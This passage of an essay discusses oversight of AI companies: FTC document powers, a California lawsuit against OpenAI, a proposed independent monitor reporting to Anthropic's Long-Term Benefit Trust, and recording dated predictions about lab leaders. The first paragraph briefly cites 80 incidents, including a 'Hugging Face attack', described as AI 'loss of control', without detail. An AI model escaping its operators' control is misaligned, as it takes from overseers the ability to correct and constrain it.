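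Consumer law will therefore probably police claims about current products but not the promises that cost the most to keep. The inquiry could still help outsiders keep their records, because the FTC can force a company to hand over documents that no assessor can demand. Most of what the FTC collects will stay confidential unless it brings a case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that case reaches trial, internal documents about those incidents may become public.

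### A monitor who works for the Trust

One critic of Anthropic's governance has proposed that a member of its alignment science team monitor the company and report regularly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ideally, the Trust would employ this person, so that Anthropic could not fire them, and they would hold no equity. Their name would be public so that colleagues would know whom to approach.

The proposal addresses a real weakness in the Trust's oversight. An Anthropic employee defending the Trust pointed out that it receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release and that the company consults it about changes to the scaling policy. But Anthropic writes those reports, and trustees with other careers have little time to find out what the reports omit. A full-time monitor who works alongside the alignment team would have a much better chance of noticing.

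METR now does some of this work and can tell the public what it finds. A monitor could show the trustees everything, including material that Anthropic would redact, and the trustees could then replace directors, which METR cannot do. The two arrangements would work well together. Anthropic has already accepted that evaluators should hold no equity.

The Trust would need money that Anthropic could not withhold, and the monitor would need a contractual right to see documents and attend meetings. A candidate from the alignment team might own millions of dollars in vested shares and would have to sell them and accept no more. Cash pay could make up for some of that. A monitor who hoped to rejoin the team might also go easy on future colleagues, so the job should probably come with a ban on returning for a few years afterwards.

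The harder problem is getting the trustees to act on bad news. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and OpenAI's board found in 2023 that its legal powers were of little use when staff sided with the chief executive. The same critic suggested that Amodei tell employees in advance that he would not manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not either. He would give up nothing by saying so unless the board did try to remove him, and staff would then find it awkward to ignore what he had said. The monitor is still worth having, because if trustees know about a breach and do nothing, others can hold them responsible for that decision.

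### Predicting people instead of trusting a company

Some people who follow Anthropic closely think one should ask who will make a particular decision and what that person is likely to do, rather than whether the company can be trusted, because its executives, directors, employees and investors want different things. On this view, a person is trustworthy, in the useful sense, if their statements make it easy to predict how they will behave in a wide range of situations.

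A commentator who holds this view doesn't think Anthropic's leaders pass that test especially well, and thinks many of their staff take them too literally. The commentator's greater worry is that the leaders fear severe misalignment less than the commentator does, so they would be more likely to keep building stronger models if tests gave ambiguous results. A sincere leader could do this without breaking any promises.

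Others replied that a company makes decisions as a company, so people can reasonably ask whether it does what it says. A voter may distrust a government's promises while trusting several of its ministers. They are right about published commitments, which are supposed to bind whoever holds the job. Their objection matters more at labs where senior people change often. OpenAI has had at least two heads of safety systems in 2026, and a prediction about the first would no longer have been useful in September.

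Current safety frameworks often leave room for judgement or don't cover a situation at all, and predictions about individuals are most useful in these cases. Researchers can record such predictions alongside the lab's promises. Each should name the person and give a date. For example, a researcher might write in January that if a test gives an unclear result before the next major launch, there is an 80% chance that the chief executive will release the model within a month anyway. After about ten predictions, the researcher can count how many came true and see whether they understand their leaders as well as they thought. Most safety staff are busy with their own research and have no time to second-guess the company's decisions, so a team could ask one person who owns no shares in the company to keep the record for everyone.
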